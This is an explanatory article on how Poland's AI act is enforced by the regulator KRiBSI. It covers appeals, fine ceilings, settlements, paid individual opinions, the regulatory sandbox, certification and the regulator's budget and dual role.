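Appeals go to the Warsaw Regional Court's competition and consumer protection court, which already hears appeals against the competition and telecoms regulators. A company has one month to appeal and pays a 1,000 zł fee. It files the appeal through KRiBSI, which has 14 days to change its decision before the case goes to court. The court can uphold, annul or change the decision. If the company wins, the court must also state whether KRiBSI acted without a legal basis or in gross breach of the law. A finding that it did could help the company claim damages from the state.

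A company has a week to appeal a warning. Konfederacja asked for a month. A week is the usual deadline for this kind of appeal in Polish civil procedure, but it is short for a company that has to explain to a judge how a complicated system works.

An appeal suspends the fine. It is less clear whether it also suspends an order to remedy the breach, because the order's 14-day deadline expires before the one-month appeal period ends. Article 108 allows KRiBSI to make a decision enforceable immediately, which suggests that other decisions are not enforceable until the court rules. But the act does not expressly suspend these orders, and its new court rules do not mention a power to suspend them. A cautious company would comply with the order while it appeals.

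KRiBSI must publish its decisions even when they are under appeal, leaving out protected secrets and marking whether each decision is final. It also keeps a public list of systems that have led to fines, with the operators' names. A company that sells software to banks or hospitals could lose more money from being listed than from a small fine.

### How large the fines can be

For breaches of the AI Act, Article 104 of the Polish act refers to the fines in Article 99 of the AI Act. Article 99 sets three maximum fines, and the Polish act adds no fine levels of its own for these breaches.

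| Breach | Maximum fine |
|---|---|
| Using or selling a banned system | €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover |
| Breaking most other duties, including transparency and high-risk duties | €15 million or 3% |
| Giving authorities incorrect, incomplete or misleading information | €7.5 million or 1% |

The higher figure applies to large companies and the lower one to small and medium-sized companies. If the call-centre operator had a turnover of €10 million, its maximum fine for a banned system would be €700,000. For a group with a turnover of €1 billion, the maximum would be €70 million. The European Commission, not KRiBSI, fines developers of general-purpose models under a separate article.

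Within these limits, KRiBSI must consider the factors in Article 99(7) and explain in its decision how they apply. They include:

- how serious the breach was, how long it lasted and how many people it affected;
- whether the company acted intentionally or negligently;
- the company's size and what it gained from the breach;
- whether it reported the breach, cooperated and tried to limit the harm;
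- fines it has already received for the same conduct.

If a company does not provide the financial data needed to calculate its fine within 14 days, KRiBSI can estimate the figures. Article 110 also rules out the general provision that lets Polish authorities waive a fine for a trivial breach. KRiBSI still has some discretion, because the factors in the AI Act apply to whether it imposes a fine as well as to the amount.

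KRiBSI may also cut a fine by 10% to 50% if the company carries out the steps in an earlier warning within three months of receiving the decision to fine it. This doesn't apply if the breach led to death or serious injury. Konfederacja wanted to raise the maximum cut to 90%, which would have let a company ignore a warning, wait to see whether KRiBSI fined it and still avoid paying most of the fine. The 50% limit in the final act leaves a smaller incentive to do this.

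The AI Act lets member states decide how far their authorities can fine public bodies. Poland's act contains no exemption or lower ceiling for them, and Nasz Dziennik reported that KRiBSI could fine public institutions as well as companies, so they appear to face the same maximums in euros as everyone else. Poland's data protection law is much more lenient, capping fines for most public bodies at 100,000 zł.

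Treating public bodies and companies equally is fair to citizens, who can suffer as much from a city's AI system as from a company's. Fines go to the state budget, so a city would lose the money it paid, but a fine on a ministry would only move money within that budget. Publicity would probably hurt a ministry more than the fine.

### Settlements

A company can avoid part of the penalty by reaching a settlement (*układ*) with KRiBSI during the proceedings. To qualify, it must have stopped or corrected the breach and must disclose all the important circumstances, including who else took part. It can also promise to repair the effects or compensate victims, but the act does not require this.

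The reductions look like this for a company that would otherwise have paid 1,000,000 zł:

| How the case started | Reduction | Fine after settlement |
|---|---|---|
| KRiBSI discovered the breach | 20–70% | 300,000–800,000 zł |
| The company stopped and reported the breach itself | 30–90% | 100,000–700,000 zł |

In exceptional circumstances, for example when the company has removed the effects of the breach, KRiBSI can waive the penalty completely.

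The ranges overlap a great deal. A company that reported itself could pay 700,000 zł while one that waited for an inspection paid 300,000 zł. KRiBSI will need to set clearly lower penalties for companies that report themselves, or they will have little reason to come forward.

Once KRiBSI agrees to negotiate, the parties have up to a month to settle, and KRiBSI can extend this by up to three months. This time does not count towards the six-month limit on proceedings. KRiBSI drafts the terms. To settle, the company must accept them in full and give up its right to appeal. If the talks fail, KRiBSI and other authorities cannot use new information from the company's statements as evidence against it. If the company breaks its promises after settling, KRiBSI can reopen the case for up to ten years.

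Under Article 70 of the Polish act, KRiBSI cannot settle a case if the breach led to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or serious harm to property or the environment. These outcomes are all "serious incidents" under Article 3(49) of the AI Act. Point (c) of that definition also covers breaches of EU duties that protect fundamental rights, but Article 70 leaves it out, so KRiBSI can settle such cases.

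The exclusion will rarely apply to KRiBSI's early cases, because the bans and transparency duties the commission now enforces mostly protect people from manipulation, surveillance and deception, which seldom damage infrastructure or property. The call-centre operator could settle, and might pay a tenth of the normal fine if it had reported itself. The worker would have no say in the terms and no guarantee of compensation, although she could still sue.

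Settlements have a good justification. Banned systems can be hard to detect from outside, and a company that explains how its system worked and who supplied it may help KRiBSI find other users. The act also gives companies several earlier chances to correct mistakes, which suits a new law. Experts told Rzeczpospolita in October that many companies were not ready for inspections, mainly because they knew little about the rules. But not knowing the rules is a weaker excuse for secretly monitoring employees than for omitting a label. It would be sensible to reserve the largest reductions for companies that report themselves and compensate the people they harmed.

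### First complaints and planned inspections

KRiBSI received the first complaints by the end of September, although the complaints procedure only took effect on 28 October. People could write to KRiBSI as soon as it existed, and it could keep early complaints to deal with after that date.

On 2 November, KRiBSI's homepage had a section for complaints but listed no inspections or decisions, and none seems to have become public since. This is not surprising after five weeks, because the notice period, the time for objections and the minimum period for carrying out recommendations add up to 51 days, not counting the inspection itself. An ordinary case is therefore unlikely to produce a fine before 2027.

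According to Rzeczpospolita, Krzypkowska said at her Senate hearing that the first inspection plan would cover emotion recognition at work, "undressing" apps that create fake nude images of real people, and tools that generate sexual images of children. The EU's ban on the last two started only on 2 December 2026. When the Sejm appointed her, Rzeczpospolita reported that she also wanted KRiBSI to deal with deepfake labelling first. That work may begin with guidance, since she planned to use general explanations of the law in the first months.

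She is unlikely to accept a company's argument that its system is a black box. In her September interview with Rzeczpospolita, she said that someone had built and trained every such system and that responsibility should stay with people.

Emotion recognition is probably the easiest of these targets to investigate. The employer using it is usually in Poland, has documents and contracts that inspectors can demand, and cannot easily disappear. Undressing apps may cause more serious harm, but their operators can work anonymously from outside the EU and ignore warnings and fines. KRiBSI will probably need help with these apps from app stores, payment companies and regulators in other countries.

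## What does the law offer companies that build or use AI?

The act gives companies two main kinds of help. They can ask KRiBSI for an individual opinion on their case or compete for a place in the regulatory sandbox. An opinion makes it easier for a company to find out its duties under the EU AI Act, and the sandbox reduces the consequences of honest mistakes, but neither removes those duties. KRiBSI can already issue opinions, but the sandbox does not seem to have opened yet.

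### Asking for an individual opinion

Articles 8 to 17 of the Polish Act, as published in Dziennik Ustaw, set up a system much like Poland's tax rulings. Anyone who has to follow the EU AI Act, or is planning something that would bring them under it, can apply. For example, a small firm building a tool that ranks CVs for employers could apply to find out whether the tool is a high-risk system.

1. The firm describes the tool in full, keeps to one issue and gives its own legal view. It might argue that the tool is not high-risk because a recruiter always makes the final choice.
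2. It pays 150 zł and declares that no authority or court is already dealing with the same facts. If the declaration is false, the opinion has no legal effect.
3. If something is missing, KRiBSI gives the firm seven days to add it.
4. KRiBSI has 30 days from the application to deliver its opinion, or 60 days in a particularly complex case.
5. If KRiBSI misses the deadline, the law treats the firm's own view as KRiBSI's opinion, and the firm gets its money back.

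KRiBSI should reject this firm's argument. The AI Act lists the evaluation of job candidates as a high-risk use, and its exemption for minor or preparatory tasks does not cover systems that profile people, as a ranking tool normally does. But if KRiBSI does not answer in time, the firm will hold a valid opinion that its tool is not high-risk.

The government defended this rule in its statement of reasons, in the Sejm file, as a way to strengthen applicants' position and make KRiBSI work efficiently. It expected the fee to discourage people from using opinions as free legal advice. The 150 zł fee will hardly do that, but the required 30-day wait between applications might. A firm with five questions would need at least four months to submit them all.

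### How far an opinion protects a company

An opinion binds KRiBSI only for the facts in the application. A firm with an opinion on its CV software, for example, will need a new one if it later adds software that analyses video interviews. An opinion also binds "other state bodies", but Article 13 defines these by reference to the bodies KRiBSI may consult, so it is unclear whether an opinion binds every public authority or only those KRiBSI consulted.

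KRiBSI can change or revoke an opinion that turns out to be wrong, for example after a court ruling or new guidance from the European Commission. It cannot change one that has had, or may have, irreversible effects. The company cannot challenge a revocation through the usual complaint procedure, but it must not suffer harm for having followed the opinion before KRiBSI changed it. If KRiBSI corrected its answer to the CV firm after a year, it could not fine the firm for relying on the old answer during that year, but the firm would have to comply from then on.

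This is strong protection in Poland, but it does not bind regulators in other EU countries or stop a rejected candidate from suing. The silence rule may also conflict with EU law, because a missed deadline alone could prevent KRiBSI from enforcing the AI Act. KRiBSI would be wise to correct mistaken opinions of this kind quickly.

Companies that ask about a system they already use also risk an inspection, because Articles 8 to 17 do not stop KRiBSI from using the description in an application as a reason to inspect the applicant. The articles contain no safeguard like the one for failed settlement talks. Asking before launching a system is therefore safer. KRiBSI could encourage more questions by promising to use applications as grounds for inspection only in serious cases.

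KRiBSI can issue general explanations, on its own initiative or on request, that are meant for everyone rather than a single applicant. In its reasons for the law, the government describes them as non-binding. However, KRiBSI can declare that an individual opinion has expired if the opinion contradicts a general explanation issued under the same law.

KRiBSI must publish both its opinions and its explanations, without names or trade secrets, and mark whether they are up to date. A company can learn from an opinion issued to a competitor but cannot claim the protection it gives. For a small regulator, explanations are probably the better use of resources, since one on recruitment software could answer the same question for hundreds of companies.

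### Who can join the sandbox

KRiBSI runs the sandbox, alone or with another Polish authority, another EU country's regulator or the EU's AI Office. Applications are open to developers, organisations that use AI, and manufacturers that sell it in their products under their own name, but not to importers or distributors.

KRiBSI chooses participants through a competition. Applicants submit a plan that covers their tests and how they will handle personal data and manage risks. A panel scores the plans, and KRiBSI approves and publishes the ranking. Applicants have seven days to appeal, and a different panel reviews the appeals.

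KRiBSI limits the total number of users and other people involved at any one time, so the number of places depends on how many people the projects affect. One popular consumer app could use as much of that limit as dozens of factory tools. Companies without an office or branch in the EU get a place only if room is left after everyone else on the list.

Participants get months of the regulator's attention. Small and medium-sized companies take part for free. Local governments pay at most twice the monthly minimum wage (9,612 zł at the 2026 rate), and everyone else pays at most four times the minimum wage (19,224 zł).

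### What participants gain

The AI Act already regulates much of how a sandbox works, and the Polish act adds the procedure.

| | AI Act, Articles 57–59 | Polish act, Articles 91–101 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Depends on the project; can be extended | 6–12 months |
| Fines | None under the AI Act if the participant follows the plan and the regulator's guidance in good faith | No separate rule |
| Damage to others | Participant remains liable | No separate rule |
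| Personal data | Data protection authority is involved | Data protection office gives opinions and keeps its powers |
| At the end | Proof of participation and a final report | The same, plus a fast, free individual opinion |

The AI Act's rules on fines and damage apply directly, so Poland did not need to repeat them. Companies are protected from fines under data protection law only if the data protection office actively helped supervise the project and gave guidance. Companies that test on personal data should therefore involve the office from the start. Article 59 of the AI Act also allows some projects to reuse data collected for another purpose, but only for important public interests such as health or the environment, so the CV firm would probably not qualify.

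If a sandbox participant breaks the conditions, KRiBSI must give it at least 30 days to fix the problem before excluding it. An inspection inside the sandbox also does not trigger the usual duty to open proceedings.

The Polish act goes further than the AI Act by letting KRiBSI exempt participants from 14 listed requirements, including technical documentation, conformity assessment and the CE mark. The list does not include human oversight, accuracy, cybersecurity, the bans or the transparency duties. It is doubtful how much KRiBSI can waive, because Articles 57 to 59 of the AI Act do not expressly allow national regulators to suspend the listed requirements. The exemption is safest for tests done before a product reaches the market.

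The exemption is also badly timed. All 14 requirements concern high-risk systems, and the EU has postponed the duties for those systems, probably until December 2027 for the listed uses. A sandbox that opened in January 2027 would have to close within a year, so its participants would benefit from the exemption for a few weeks at most. The first group will benefit more from the regulator's advice than from the exemption.

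Participants can ask for an individual opinion on their system within 90 days of receiving proof of participation. KRiBSI has 14 days to answer, but the silence rule does not apply, so the company gains nothing if the answer is late. The proof and the final report may be more useful to companies that need outside certification, because the AI Act requires certifying bodies to take them into account favourably.

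### Has the sandbox opened?

On 27 July, deputy minister Dariusz Standerski said the sandbox would exist within three to four months, according to Bankier.pl's *AI pod kontrolą państwa. Powstanie pierwsza taka piaskownica regulacyjna w UE* (2026). That period ended in late November. On 2 November, KRiBSI's homepage offered individual opinions and complaints but no sandbox, and KRiBSI does not seem to have announced a competition since.

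The schedule was optimistic. On 10 August, the Centrum Projektów Polska Cyfrowa, an agency under the digital affairs ministry, was still inviting applications to build the sandbox's central portal and a secure test environment, according to Do Rzeczy's *Polska piaskownica AI. Ogłoszono nabór* (2026). The call was not for companies that wanted to test their systems. The agency mainly distributes EU money for digital projects, so EU funds are a likely source of financing. Article 103 of the Polish act lets the minister supply the technology and use both state and EU money for AI projects.

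The AI Act originally required every member state to have a sandbox running by 2 August 2026. The Omnibus moved the deadline to 2 August 2027, which gives Poland time to finish the test environment before admitting companies.

Poland's AI sandbox is not the EU's first, because Spain had already chosen participants for its own in 2025. Bankier.pl's headline, which called the Polish sandbox the first of its kind in the EU, may refer to a sandbox shared between countries. By late August Poland was finalising an agreement with Czechia and Lithuania, according to Interia Biznes' *Piaskownice AI coraz bliżej. Polska finalizuje porozumienie z Czechami i Litwą*. A shared sandbox would help a start-up that wants to sell in all three countries, since an opinion from KRiBSI alone does not bind the other two regulators.

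### Who certifies high-risk systems

Some high-risk systems will need an outside assessment before sale, although developers can assess most systems in the listed uses, including recruitment, themselves. The Polish Centre for Accreditation (PCA) accredits assessment bodies after checking their competence. An accredited body then applies electronically to the digital affairs minister, who, rather than KRiBSI, authorises it and notifies it to the European Commission and the other member states. For medical devices, the head of the medicines and medical devices office handles notification instead, so that a body need not go through the process twice.

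### Is there enough money?

The ministry presented the law as a solid legal framework that favours innovation, according to netTG.pl's *AI pod kontrolą i z zielonym światłem dla biznesu*. Business groups doubted this from the start, and Krajowa Izba Gospodarcza's *Opinia Krajowej Izby Gospodarczej do projektu ustawy o systemach sztucznej inteligencji* (2024) rejected the first draft as inadequate for the market and for what Poland needed to do in the coming years. The Polish Information Processing Society's *Ile kosztuje AIA* (2025) looked at regulation more generally and treated the costs to companies and citizens as an important measure of its quality.

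Most of those costs come from the AI Act, so the Polish act can help companies mainly by reducing uncertainty and not adding new duties. Trade unions wanted the act to require employers to assess how AI would affect pay, working conditions and equality before introducing it. The ministry replied in the consultation table on gov.pl that the bill was meant to carry out existing obligations, and the final act contains no such duty.

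Reducing uncertainty takes staff, and Article 126 limits what the state can spend. The limit is 9.30 million zł for 2026 and 23.74 million for 2027, rising to 29.68 million in 2035, for a ten-year total of about 248 million. The article doesn't set a number of posts, but if each specialist cost 250,000 zł a year, including contributions and equipment, the entire 2027 limit would pay for about 95 people.

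That may be enough for the bans, the transparency duties and a modest number of opinions, but the later limits are harder to defend. In 2028, the first full year in which most high-risk duties should apply, the limit rises by only 1.8%. After that it grows by about 3% a year, which may not keep up with specialists' salaries. The planned law on high-risk systems could provide more money and involve other authorities, but until then KRiBSI has to plan within these limits.

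According to the government's reasons, if the chair had to cut costs to stay within the limit, KRiBSI would set priorities and postpone some tasks, but its legal duties would remain. The sandbox would be easy to delay, but individual opinions would not, because the applicant gets the answer it wanted whenever KRiBSI misses a deadline.

### Can one body promote and police AI?

The government defended KRiBSI's double role, arguing that the commission should influence the market by inspiring and educating companies as well as inspecting them. The EU's AI Act partly supports this argument, since it provides for national authorities to run sandboxes and advise small companies.

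Industry worried more that KRiBSI would do too little for development than that it would be too friendly to companies. PIIT's *Stanowisko do projektu ustawy o systemach sztucznej inteligencji (UC71)* (2025) argued that the proposed design would not create a body capable of broad dialogue and balanced AI development. PIIT wanted people nominated by business, science and civil society on the commission itself and did not consider the Social Council an adequate substitute. The ministry kept them in an advisory role. This was the right choice for decisions on fines, because companies should not help choose the people who may punish them. However, it leaves researchers and start-ups with no vote on how the sandbox works.

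While the Sejm was working on the bill, ZPF, an association of financial companies, called for supervision that was clear, proportionate and consistent with the rules its members already follow. The financial regulator has a seat on KRiBSI, which should help keep the commission's supervision consistent with those rules.

Krzypkowska has leaned towards the supportive role but still plans inspections. Rzeczpospolita reported that she called sandboxes a priority at the Senate hearing where she named her first inspection targets.

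The greater danger is that if KRiBSI is short of staff, it will move them from complaints to opinions. A company that pays 150 zł for an opinion gets an answer within 30 or 60 days, or its own position is accepted by default, while a person who complains about a system has no specific deadline to rely on. KRiBSI could counter this by setting its own public deadline for complaints and keeping separate teams for advice and inspections, so that the people who helped a company design its system do not later investigate it.
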